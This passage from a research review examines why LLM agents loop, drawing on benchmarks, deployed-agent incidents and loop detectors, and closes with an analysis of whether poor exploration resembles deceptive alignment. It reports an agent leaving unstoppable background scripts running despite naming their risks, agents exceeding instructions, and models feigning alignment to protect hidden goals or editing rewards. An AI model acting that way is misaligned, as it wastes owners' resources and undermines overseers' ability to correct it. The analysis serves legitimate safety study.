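Larger models usually looped less, but the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model looped slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter one on Frozen Lake. Longer reasoning also had mixed effects. The "Thinking" version of the small Qwen model looped much less than the "Instruct" version in the web shop, but more in Sudoku.

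The strongest models hardly looped but still failed often. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a loop ratio of zero on the web shop tasks, yet completed only 43% of them.

In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026) found far more loops in strong models. They used a game in which the player gets from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. At each step, the model saw the names of up to 50 links and a list of the pages it had already visited. It had 30 steps to reach the target, and the shortest route in hard games took seven or eight.

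Gemini 3 Pro revisited a page in 13% of easy games and won 62% of those. In hard games, it revisited a page 86% of the time and won 10% of those games. It won all the hard games in which it never revisited a page. Claude Opus 4.5 revisited a page in 92% of hard games and won 12% of those.

These rates are high partly because Ziomek and colleagues count any second visit to a page as a loop. If a player tries three different links from the same page and returns after each, the game contains a loop by their definition, but its loop ratio in *TIDE* is zero because no round trip repeats the one before. Going back may also be the sensible way out of a dead end.

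Models that revisited pages more often won fewer games, but this doesn't show that the revisits caused the losses. A model that wins in eight steps has less time to revisit pages than one that is still searching at step 30. The low recovery rates are more informative, since they show that a strong model seldom recovers after going off course in a hard game.

Ziomek and colleagues also read the reasoning in 18 games played by Gemini 3 and 18 played by Claude Opus 4.5. In nearly all the games with loops, the model wrote that it had returned to an earlier page, but it often kept alternating between the same pages. In one game, Gemini went from the Parthenon page to the Athens page at steps 9 and 15, for much the same reasons. At step 26, it noted the repetition, chose Ephesus instead and went on to win. In another game, it spent most of steps 8 to 30 alternating between the pages on Bawal and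 Rewari, two places in India.

Newer models did not consistently do better. Gemini 3.1 won 29% of hard games, up from 23% for Gemini 3. But GPT-5.2 won 10%, compared with 15% for GPT-5, and Claude Opus 4.6 won 16%, compared with 18% for Opus 4.5. There were 100 hard games, so the two Claude models differed by about two games. Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 are the newest models in any of these studies, but their developers have since released newer ones.

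### Agents that stop testing other possibilities

*OdysseyArena* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave models tasks with hidden rules. In one, the agent has 200 steps to turn on all the lights in a network, but flipping one switch may affect several lights. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model on this task, succeeded in 44% of attempts, and humans succeeded in 82%. The strongest models succeeded almost every time when given the rules, so they could apply the rules but often failed to discover them.

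For most models, the success rate levelled off after an initial period of exploration, so extra time helped little. Weaker models often did worse than an agent that acted at random.

Xu and colleagues read 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In 38 of them, the agent explored too narrowly, settling on a poor strategy without systematically testing others. In 27, it gathered useful information but then failed to use it. In 13, it kept repeating invalid actions despite feedback that they had failed. Only 2 runs showed an inability to plan. These problems could overlap, and at least four runs combined narrow exploration with repeated invalid actions. Counting repeated invalid actions would therefore have missed most of the 38 runs with narrow exploration.

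The test setup may have contributed to these failures. The researchers gave the agent a record of its earlier actions and their results, but left out its earlier reasoning to save space. An agent that had worked out a theory about the lights therefore had to work it out again at the next step. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement of what the agent should have tried.

### The pull of text already in the context

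Repeated text can make a loop harder to leave. In two looping responses by the small OpenThinker3 model, the probability of the most likely next token rose towards 1 as the text repeated. Pipis and colleagues produced the same effect in their graph by making one in a thousand training examples an endless loop between the start and the junction. At a temperature of 0.2, the average number of returns to the start per test rose from 6 to 34. A little repetition in the training text may be enough to make loops much longer.

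A better model can also get stuck when it continues such text. When QwQ-32B took over the problem about divisibility by 22 at the first contradiction, it corrected the student's mistake in all five attempts. When it took over later, after the student had begun repeating a list of sums, it continued the loop in all five attempts. The inherited text probably caused the difference, although the later takeover also came at a different part of the problem.

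Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how much a single failed action contributes. He used six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, in a simulated office where an agent calls tools to look up contacts or create appointments. He compared the probability of the same faulty call a before and after the model saw it fail:

G = ln π(a | C) − ln π(a | C, a, error)

where C is the context before the attempt. G should be positive, because an error message ought to make an agent less likely to try the same thing again. Instead, it was negative for all six models. Among four possible calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

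At temperature zero, the models would have written exactly the same call again in 19% of cases on average. Nearly all of these cases came from the three SmolLM2 models, which had rates of 43%, 41% and 27%. One Qwen model had a rate of 3%. The other Qwen model and the Llama model never repeated the whole call exactly, although the call's probability rose for them too.

The failed call and the error message enter the context together. To separate their effects, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't indicate success or failure. For the smallest model, the log-probability of the failed call rose by 21.7 with the neutral reply and by 23.9 with the error, so the call's presence in the context accounted for about 90% of the rise. In a second test, where three of the models repaired faulty programs, real error messages made repetition slightly less likely, but having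 the earlier program in the context had a much larger effect in the opposite direction.

This explains why some obvious remedies don't work. Telling the agent not to repeat a failed call left the call's probability about the same. Deleting the failed attempt multiplied exact repeats by 2.6, because an agent at temperature zero makes the same choice whenever it sees the same context. Ghosh and colleagues' guessing agent repeated its wrong labels in a similar way. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the unwanted effect and nearly all the exact repeats.

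Gumaan wrote the failing calls himself so that every model would face the same ones. This makes the comparison fair but doesn't show how often the models would make these mistakes on their own. Within each family, the effect was weaker in larger models. A line through his six results reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time puts that point anywhere from 20 to 79 billion, and Gumaan warns against relying on it.

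### Fewer loops with less accurate feedback

If accurate feedback can encourage repetition, less accurate feedback might reduce it. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, found signs of this with a lockbox, a puzzle with four moving parts that block one another in a hidden pattern. OpenAI's o1 model chose which part a robot arm should move and had 20 moves to open the box. The model received either camera images or an exact description of the parts, and succeeded in 8 of 10 trials in each case. But it reached that success rate after 11 moves with images and 15 with the exact description, even though it misread the result of a move much more often with images.

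To test whether the misreadings themselves had helped, Zenkri and Brock ran a simulated lockbox with GPT-4o and sometimes reported the opposite of what a move had done. With accurate reports, the model opened the box in 23% of 30 trials. When 40% of the reports were false, it succeeded in about two thirds of trials and was about a quarter less likely to repeat a sequence of three or more moves. Reports with that many errors are little better than coin tosses, so the improvement can't have come from better information about the puzzle. With even more false reports, loops became more common again and the success rate fell.

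False reports may have helped by making the model try moves it would otherwise have avoided, much as a higher temperature does. But the experiment changed the feedback, not the loops themselves, so the drop in looping may be a side effect of whatever improved the results. Zenkri and Brock call it only a candidate explanation. Both models are also several generations old.

### Which explanation fits which loop

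Imperfect learning is the best-supported cause of text loops at low temperatures. It is consistent with the differences in looping between student and teacher models and between hard and easy problems, and Pipis and colleagues could produce or remove loops in their graph by changing how hard the choice was to learn. Models' tendency to keep repeating text explains why a loop continues, but something else must cause the first mistake or repetition. The direct evidence for this tendency comes mostly from very small models.

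Too little exploration is harder to assess as a cause because the phrase partly describes the behaviour itself. When Gemini alternates between two Wikipedia pages, it may never have learned to look for alternatives, it may not know of any, or the repetition in its list of visited pages may be causing it to continue the loop. Researchers could separate these possibilities by restarting the agent from the middle of a recorded loop and changing one thing at a time. If replacing the list with a summary ended the loop, the repeated text would be the likely cause. If a hint about a better route ended it, the agent probably lacked knowledge. If neither worked but an instruction to try an unvisited page did, the agent was able to explore but had not done so without being told.

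None of these studies varied how widely a language model explored during reinforcement learning, so they can't show whether more exploration in training would have prevented the loops. More direct evidence comes from Ye and colleagues' experiment, in which practice at exploring halved the loops in failed ALFWorld runs.

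## Reports from agents in use

Ye and colleagues stopped their agents after 100 steps. An agent in use may run for days, and the software around it controls when the model is called, how much of the agent's history the model receives and when the agent stops. That software can make the agent repeat itself regardless of what the model learned in training.

### Conversations and scripts with no end

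Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave language-model agents email accounts, a chat server, files and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. In one test, they tried four times to get an agent called Ash into a loop, the last two times with another agent, Flux. Both agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open model, and someone other than their owner gave the instructions.

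The first attempt failed. Ash had to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, and it stopped after about three minutes. In the second attempt, Ash had to write the time into the file at each check, so the file would always change. Ash wrote one script to update the file and another to watch it, started both in the background and reported that the setup was complete. Neither script had a stopping condition. When the person asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop later. It left the two scripts running anyway and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

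In the third attempt, Ash contacted Flux to compare notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own chat messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare the two. Flux sorted out the confusion after about six minutes and ended the conversation.

The fourth attempt produced the longest exchange. The person told each agent to answer whatever the other posted and add a follow-up question. The agents did this for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Flux also scheduled a recurring job to check for new messages indefinitely. Shapira and colleagues say in one place that the conversation was still going on, and in another that it lasted over a week before the owner intervened. They don't say what ended the scripts or the recurring job.

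The nine-day exchange is less alarming than its length suggests, because the agents used 60,000 tokens, only about 6,700 a day. They weren't repeating themselves, since they went on to design a protocol for coordinating their work. Their task had no end, and an agent that stopped replying would have disobeyed its instructions. It isn't clear that more exploration in training would have changed that. The scripts are a clearer failure, because Ash could describe the problem but did nothing about it. They show poor judgement about when a job is finished rather than a failure to try alternatives.

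In another case from the same study, the agent Ash, under pressure from a researcher, announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but each time it responded to the next message. The software kept the exchange going by starting a new turn whenever someone addressed Ash, and Ash had no way to mute the channel.

People can also see a loop where there is none. The test began with an accident in which two agents, Ash and Flux, seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut Flux down. A user had in fact been prompting them every few messages, but without the full log the incident would have been recorded as a runaway loop.

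### Programs that never tell the agent to stop

Developers normally limit how many times an agent may call a model or a tool. In *When Agents Do Not Stop* (July 2026), Hou, Wang and colleagues searched 6,549 agent projects on the code-sharing site GitHub for loops without an effective limit. Their tool reads the code without running it. It maps which parts can trigger one another, looks for cycles that could keep calling a model or adding to its history, and checks whether any limit covers the whole cycle. It reported 74 potential unbounded loops, and manual review confirmed 68 of them (91.9%) in 47 projects. The other six had limits that were hard to recognize from the code.

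One confirmed case is in a project called LiteRAG. The program prompts a language model for a plan and tries to convert the answer into a usable form. If the conversion fails, the program ignores the error and prompts the model again, with no cap on attempts, time or cost. A developer could easily miss this in testing, because if one answer in ten is unusable and each attempt is independent, the program needs only 1.1 calls on average. But if an unusual request leads to an unusable answer every time, the program keeps calling the model indefinitely.

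A limit of five attempts would end that loop whichever model supplied the plans. All 68 faults are likewise in the program around the model, so they are not evidence about exploration in training. Even a model that explored very well could run up a bill in such a program.

The scan doesn't show how often agents loop, either. The 47 projects, 0.7% of the total, contain code that permits endless repetition, but Hou and colleagues did not count the runs in which it happened. They also left out cases where the lack of progress isn't visible in the code, such as when an agent opens and closes the same drawer until it reaches its limit. The tool also missed seven faults that they confirmed when they checked the extra alerts from two other methods.

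### Weeks inside a children's game

Long public runs of Pokémon come closer to showing how a model itself gets stuck. Players of these games explore towns and caves, collect creatures and fight a series of opponents. In March 2025, Joel Zhang, a developer with no ties to Google, began streaming a run of Pokémon Blue by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model finished the game after 813 hours. A second run, with a newer version of the model and a finished program around it, took 406.5 hours.

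Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes several ways in which the agent got stuck. Once its context had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens, it tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. This fits measurements by Pipis and colleagues and by Gumaan in much smaller models, which were more likely to produce a piece of text if it was already in the context. However, Google calls the observation anecdotal and gives no comparison with a shorter history at the same point in the game. Some of the causation may also run the other way, since an agent that has been stuck for a long time accumulates a long record of the same actions.

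Wrong beliefs caused other delays. At one point in Pokémon Blue, the player must give a thirsty guard a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake, the guard wants a special tea, which doesn't exist in the original. The agent spent many hours looking for the tea. For the second run, Zhang told the model to play as if it had never seen the game. This seems to have prevented several such mistakes, but it may also have kept the model from using correct knowledge.

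These errors lasted because the program kept summaries and goals in the context, where a false statement could remain for a long time. A second copy of Gemini reviewed the agent's play every 25 turns to catch such errors, but it sometimes contributed to the fixations. The agent resembled the greedy diner, except that its mistaken belief came from another version of the game and remained in its notes.

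Some puzzles trapped the agent because the goal looked close but could only be reached by a long detour. In one maze of moving floors, the exit lay to the south, but the route to it was indirect. When the program had a separate copy of the same model plan the whole route at once, the copy solved the maze on the first try. So the model could find the route, and the agent's difficulty came at least partly from working step by step.

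The agent could also get unstuck by exploring. On a sloping road, it got trapped on a square because the program couldn't send button presses fast enough for it to leave. Walking, digging and using an escape rope all failed. After four hours, it thought of flying to another town. Players of the ordinary game never face this trap, so the agent is unlikely to have memorized the solution.

Claude had similar trouble in its runs of Pokémon Red, which Anthropic started with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, based on an interview with the project's lead developer, David Hershey, describes a promising run that turned into an endless series of bad decisions. Claude had not realized that it needed to talk to a character called Bill. GamesRadar's *An AI's mission to teach itself Pokemon Red* describes another run, in which Claude spent dozens of hours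 trying to leave Cerulean City and got out. Then, while trying to reach a character near the gym, it jumped down a ledge and was trapped in the city again.

A later Claude model did beat the game, after more than a year of attempts. *On Getting Unstuck*, an essay about this, credits better tools as well as better models, and says that Claude had often written down a guess and then treated it as fact. It lists times when Claude got stuck, including four days spent trying to cut through the roof of a gym. But the essayist got that list by asking Claude Opus 4.7 for its favourites, so it is a second-hand selection of funny failures.

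The blog post *Claude Plays Pokemon* points out that Anthropic had not explicitly trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to play the game. This gap in training could explain why the model got stuck, but the model may still have practised exploring in other tasks, and these accounts don't describe its training in enough detail to tell. The eventual successes don't show whether the gap was the cause, because the models, their instructions and their tools all changed along the way.

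### A repetitive assistant with a software bug

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that the quality of its answers had dropped. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three separate changes to the product, one of which made Claude "forgetful and repetitive".

The software normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. On March 26, Anthropic released an update meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software instead cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session, and Claude kept working with less and less of that record. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

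Among these cases, this is the best-supported explanation of repetition in a released product, because Anthropic could inspect the code and knew when the change had gone out. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 behaved differently without being retrained, because the software showed them less of their earlier reasoning. The agents that Xu and colleagues tested also lacked their earlier reasoning, which may be part of why they explored narrowly.

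Gemini repeated old actions when its context was very long, and Claude repeated itself when the software deleted its reasoning. Repetition can therefore occur with too much history or too little, so a developer can't prevent loops simply by keeping more or less of it. Prevention depends on whether the context still includes what the model tried, why, and what happened.

Anthropic needed more than a week to find the bug, even with full access to the code. The update had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated tests, and the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. Outsiders who noticed the repetition in those weeks could easily have concluded that the model itself had become worse.

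### How software catches a loop

Some agent software watches for repetition while the agent works. OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector* documents the rule in OpenHands, an open-source system for running coding agents. The detector is on by default and examines everything since the user's last message for five patterns:

| Pattern | Counts as stuck after |
|---|---|
| The same action brings the same result | 4 times |
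| The same action leads to an error | 3 times |
| The agent sends messages in a row without user input or progress | 3 messages |
| Two pairs of action and result alternate | 6 cycles |
| The history repeatedly overflows the model's context | No number given |

The detector ignores differences in timestamps and ID numbers. It treats two actions as the same if the tool, the content and the agent's stated reasoning all match. If an agent lists a folder four times and sees the same files each time, the software can stop the run or let the developer's program take a corrective step.

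The rule would have caught the agent in Ye and colleagues' experiment that kept trying to cool a mug from the wrong place, if the agent gave the same reasoning each time. It would miss an agent that repeats a command but words its reasoning differently, or one that repeats a cycle of three actions. It would also have missed most of what Ash and Flux did, because their messages kept changing and a script that runs forever in the background appears in the conversation as a single completed action.

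A stricter rule would interrupt useful work more often. For example, an agent waiting for a long program to finish may have to check its status several times and get the same answer. OpenRouter's *Doom-Loop Detection* describes a similar detector that is off by default. It lets developers define which calls count as the same and exempt tools that can be called repeatedly without harm.

Stopping a run saves money but doesn't complete the task, so OpenRouter can also hand a single turn to a stronger model and then return to the cheaper one. Timing probably matters, because the stronger model in Pipis and colleagues' takeover test helped only when it took over early. Pushing a stuck agent to try other things could make it do too much. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that agents that search widely in use can act beyond their instructions.

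### Missing counts and missing histories

These reports do not show how often agents in use get stuck. Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that failures were possible and explicitly did not estimate their frequency. The Pokémon runs are a few very long games that people watched partly because the failures were entertaining. Anthropic does not say what share of sessions its bug affected. Loop detectors could provide a base rate if the companies that run them published how many runs they stopped, how many runs there were in total, and what rule they used. Someone would also have to check a sample by hand for harmless repeats that the rule stopped and loops that it missed.

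Even a reliable rate would not show whether training was responsible. To find out, a developer would have to keep the full record of a failed run, including the exact model, its instructions, its temperature and everything its tools returned, and link it to a record of how the model was trained. The developer could then restart the run just before the loop, using copies of the model saved at different stages of training. If copies from before reinforcement learning usually escaped the loop and later ones did not, there would be good reason to suspect the training. To attribute the problem to exploration in particular, the developer would still need to compare two models trained alike except in how widely they explored. None of these reports includes such a comparison.

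## The argument that poor exploration and deception are one phenomenon

A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, argued that deceptive alignment and poor exploration are the same thing. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because it expects this to serve a different goal later. If it stops behaving well once its developers release it, it could do far more harm than a stuck agent, which wastes its owner's time and money.

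The discussion followed a post, *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, about agents whose every decision serves one fixed goal. The post argues that training in enough varied situations pushes an agent towards the goal its reward implies, because any substitute goal eventually earns a low score in some situation and training then corrects it. The commenter objects that this works only if the agent visits the situations where its substitute goal fails. A simple agent may avoid them by accident and a sophisticated one on purpose. The commenter concludes that bad exploration and deceptive alignment are "names for the same phenomenon at different levels of ...".

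If poor exploration and deception are one phenomenon, agents that get stuck in small games are early, harmless cases of deception, and researchers could use them to study the danger. Otherwise, fixing poor exploration might do nothing about deception.

### How habits escape correction

A training update depends on the reward function, which the designer writes, and on the agent's behaviour, which determines where that function applies. For a policy-gradient method, the average update is

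E[ A(s, a)·∇ ln π(a | s) ], with s and a drawn from the agent's own behaviour

where A(s, a) is the advantage of action a in situation s, and the second factor is the change to the network that makes a more likely there. A situation that the agent never reaches contributes nothing to this average. A better action may be available there, but its advantage affects training only if the agent takes it.

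Suppose an agent's habits work in 95% of easy situations and 20% of hard ones. If it meets both kinds equally often, it succeeds 57.5% of the time. If it drifts into spending 95% of its time in easy situations, its success rate rises to about 91%, although it has not improved at either kind. Failures in hard situations, which it could have learned from, fall from 40% of its experience to 4%.

The commenter compares this to image generators that train against a second network, which is trained to distinguish their pictures from real ones. A generator can fool the second network more often by making better pictures of everything, or by making only the kinds of picture it is already good at. The latter, called mode collapse, is easier and common.

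In another of the commenter's thought experiments, a strong chess program gets a new reward of 1 for marching its king unprotected towards the enemy pawns and 0 for everything else. The program has already learned to keep its king safe, so its practice games never reach a position that earns the reward. The reward therefore has no effect, even though the program could easily earn it.

### Five agents, from reflex to reflection

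The post's author asked how poor exploration could turn into deception step by step. The commenter answered with five imaginary agents.

The simplest example is a racing agent without memory. It develops a slight bias that makes it spin in circles, so it almost stops earning rewards. In the example its policy then freezes, but that depends on the training method. If the update is proportional to the reward, an agent that earns nothing doesn't change. If a critic still predicts a reward of 0.5, the advantage of spinning is −0.5, so spinning becomes less likely until the critic learns to predict zero. The CoastRunners boat also circled, but it earned points by doing so. OpenAI's *faulty reward functions* suggests that a very small amount of evaluative feedback might have kept the boat from circling. The boat needed feedback that contradicted its score, whereas the spinning agent would need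 a reward of any kind to start learning again.

The next agent, which estimates the value of each action, comes to a fork in the road. It once had bad luck on the left path, so its estimates for that path are negative. It usually goes right, and if it strays left, it soon turns back because it estimates a higher value for turning back. This is the greedy diner's mistake spread over several steps, but this agent also undoes its accidental exploration.

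The third agent is a chess program that looks several moves ahead and trains against schoolchildren. In "expert" mode it earns a reward only for winning. In "novice" mode it also earns a little each turn for keeping the two sides' pieces balanced, to make games fairer for beginners. The program learns to keep the balance for a long time by avoiding any line of play in which either side could be checkmated. Novice mode strengthens this habit, and the program never learns to play well in expert mode. If a win is worth 1 and each balanced turn 0.02, a stalled game of 100 turns earns 2, so stalling is the better choice in novice mode. Poor exploration explains only the failure in expert mode, where stalling earns nothing.

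The fourth is a chatbot that helps people with tasks online and trains on the sessions that users rate as successful. It tends to search with Google, which gives worse results for its Chinese-speaking users. Because these users give lower ratings, the next reward model learns to score English text above Mandarin, and the chatbot learns to steer conversations into English. It then has fewer of the sessions that would reveal its weakness. Abboud and Gal's grid agents had a similar problem, because their reward network learned from recordings of the agents' own narrow behaviour.

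The last agent browses the web and makes plans that take its own thinking into account. A source it trusted once told it that reading conspiracy theories is dangerous. Whenever it comes across a page containing one, it remembers the warning and leaves without storing anything, and it may blacklist the site that linked there. It plans ahead to stay ignorant of conspiracy theories, even as it comes to know more than any human about other subjects.

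In the commenter's view, all five agents have the same feedback loop, but later agents in the series have more foresight and represent their goals in more sophisticated ways.

### What deceptive alignment requires

The post had set a stricter test. A deceptively aligned agent knows the intended goal, G, and knows that doing well at G strengthens the abilities it uses. But it cares about something else, V. When it notices that it has become more capable, it tries harder at G so that training will preserve the improvement, which it can later use for V. Its abilities therefore keep growing while its own goal remains V.

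*Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI*, another LessWrong post, gives two reasons why a model might do this. The model might reason that good outputs will keep further training from changing its inclinations. Or it might want something it can get only after release, and expect good outputs to lead to its release.

The spinning agent has no such beliefs, and it doesn't perform well. It also stops improving, which is the main point of the objection. Suppose a racing agent is rewarded only for winning, but has a habit of making artful circles on the way. Training may leave the habit in place for a while, but it favours shorter circles and does nothing to make them more artful. If a win starts out worth 1 and loses 1% of its value with each step, it is worth 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.33 if a detour adds 10 more. The author therefore expects an agent without deceptive abilities either to move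 closer to the intended goal or to stop developing. An agent would already have to be advanced to use training for its own purposes.

The commenter replies that agents can also learn from things other than reward. A baby reaching for a bottle notices that its arm is off course and corrects the next movement. An artificial agent might likewise learn from the difference between what it intended and what happened, or use its memory to practise circles within a single race. General problem-solving skill also helps with any goal, so training can improve the skill without changing the goal.

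The author doubts that a simple agent would develop the ability to practise, and points out that even if it did, racing skill would still have an advantage, because practice within a race can improve both skills but selection between races improves only the one that wins. The two come closer to agreement when they limit the argument to agents that learn only from a reward at the end of each episode. The commenter is then willing to accept much of the author's account, but doubts that such agents would ever become sophisticated. The author admits to not having considered other ways of learning in the original post.

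### Whether the examples close the gap

| Agent | What keeps correction away | Does it score well in training? | Does it behave well to protect another goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing agent | It earns almost no reward | No | No |
| Agent at the fork | It turns back from the left path | Only if the right path is good | No |
| Chess program | It avoids positions that could end in checkmate | In novice mode | No |
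| Chatbot | It steers users into English | Yes | No |
| Browsing model | It leaves certain pages | Possibly | No |
| Deceptively aligned model | It does what its trainers reward | Yes | Yes |

Foresight increases from the racing agent to the browsing model, but none of the five is deceptively aligned. Each keeps its habit by avoiding the situations in which training would correct it. A deceptively aligned model can enter those situations without being corrected, because it behaves there as its trainers want.

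This difference affects which remedies work. A trainer can supply the missing feedback by starting the agent that faces the fork partway down the left path, or by sending the chatbot more Chinese-speaking users. The same remedy could leave a deceptively aligned model's goal unchanged, because the model would behave well in the new situations too.

Training eventually stops changing all of these agents much, and the commenter could answer that this is what they have in common. But the same happens to an agent that has learned exactly what its designers wanted, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of the shopping assistant. Nobody would call that agent mildly deceptive, so two failures aren't the same just because training has stopped correcting them.

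A dog that stays off the sofa only while its owner is in the room may be a better intermediate case. It behaves well exactly where misbehaviour has been punished, and it needs no theory of its own training to do this. The dog has tried the sofa both with and without its owner there and has learned that the outcomes differ, so its problem isn't poor exploration. This suggests that a gradual path to deception might begin with gaps in supervision rather than gaps in the agent's experience.

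A model that knows it is being trained could also deliberately avoid exploring a behaviour so that training cannot reinforce it. The browsing model is the closest of the five to this because it plans to keep its own gap, but it does so to avoid a danger it has read about, not to deceive its trainers.

Similar behaviour wouldn't show that poor exploration and deception are one phenomenon either. *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (2025) treats deceptive alignment and goal drift as distinct failures, and points out that different internal failures can look identical to a human evaluator. Someone who sees only that a model avoids a page can't tell whether it is acting on a habit, a mistaken belief or a plan.

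### Which parts have experimental support

The 5 × 5 grid, Suau and colleagues' work on policy confounding, and Abboud and Gal's tests with more exploration all provide evidence that the feedback loop occurs in simple agents. These experiments change what the agent experiences, so they are better evidence than the fact that a stuck agent resembles a story about one.

The evidence supports only the lower end of the series. The chess program, the chatbot and the browsing model are thought experiments. Each is plausible, and the chatbot would be fairly easy to study by varying the mix of languages in its sessions. But confirming all three would show only that capable agents can narrow their own experience. The further step, from avoiding correction to performing well for the sake of a hidden goal, rests on analogy. Evidence that a model had deceived its trainers would not be enough to establish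 this step, because the model might have learned to deceive without any failure of exploration.

### When continued learning corrects a wrong goal

A more hopeful argument based on the same feedback is that an agent that keeps learning in use will usually correct a misgeneralized goal, because it acts on the goal, receives less reward than it estimated and revises its estimates. Suppose a CoinRun agent kept learning after the coin had moved, and estimated that reaching the end of each level would earn 10 points, but received none. If its estimate fell by 10% after each level, it would drop below 1 point after 22 levels. The agent would still have to run into the coin by chance to learn that the coin earns points.

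Strong learners overcome early lessons. A chess program that learns by playing itself soon discovers that losing its queen is usually bad, yet AlphaZero, which learned this way, could still recognize a good queen sacrifice. An agent capable of running a company or doing original science would presumably also need to explore well enough to get past the first strategy that worked.

The argument has two recognized exceptions. The first is when an agent does something irreversible, such as editing its own reward function or copying itself. A bad result then comes too late to help, as with Cohen and colleagues' agent in the pit. The second is when an agent deliberately avoids certain situations. The agent at the fork could keep learning for years and still be wrong about the left path, so continued learning fails in the commenter's feedback loop.

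An agent also can't correct a mistake that doesn't affect its reward. If people can't tell whether an agent's plan is good, their ratings can't correct its judgement of the plan. Two goals may also lead to the same behaviour for years and differ only in cases the reward has never covered. And many systems don't learn during use, so a disappointing result doesn't change their behaviour until someone records it and retrains them.
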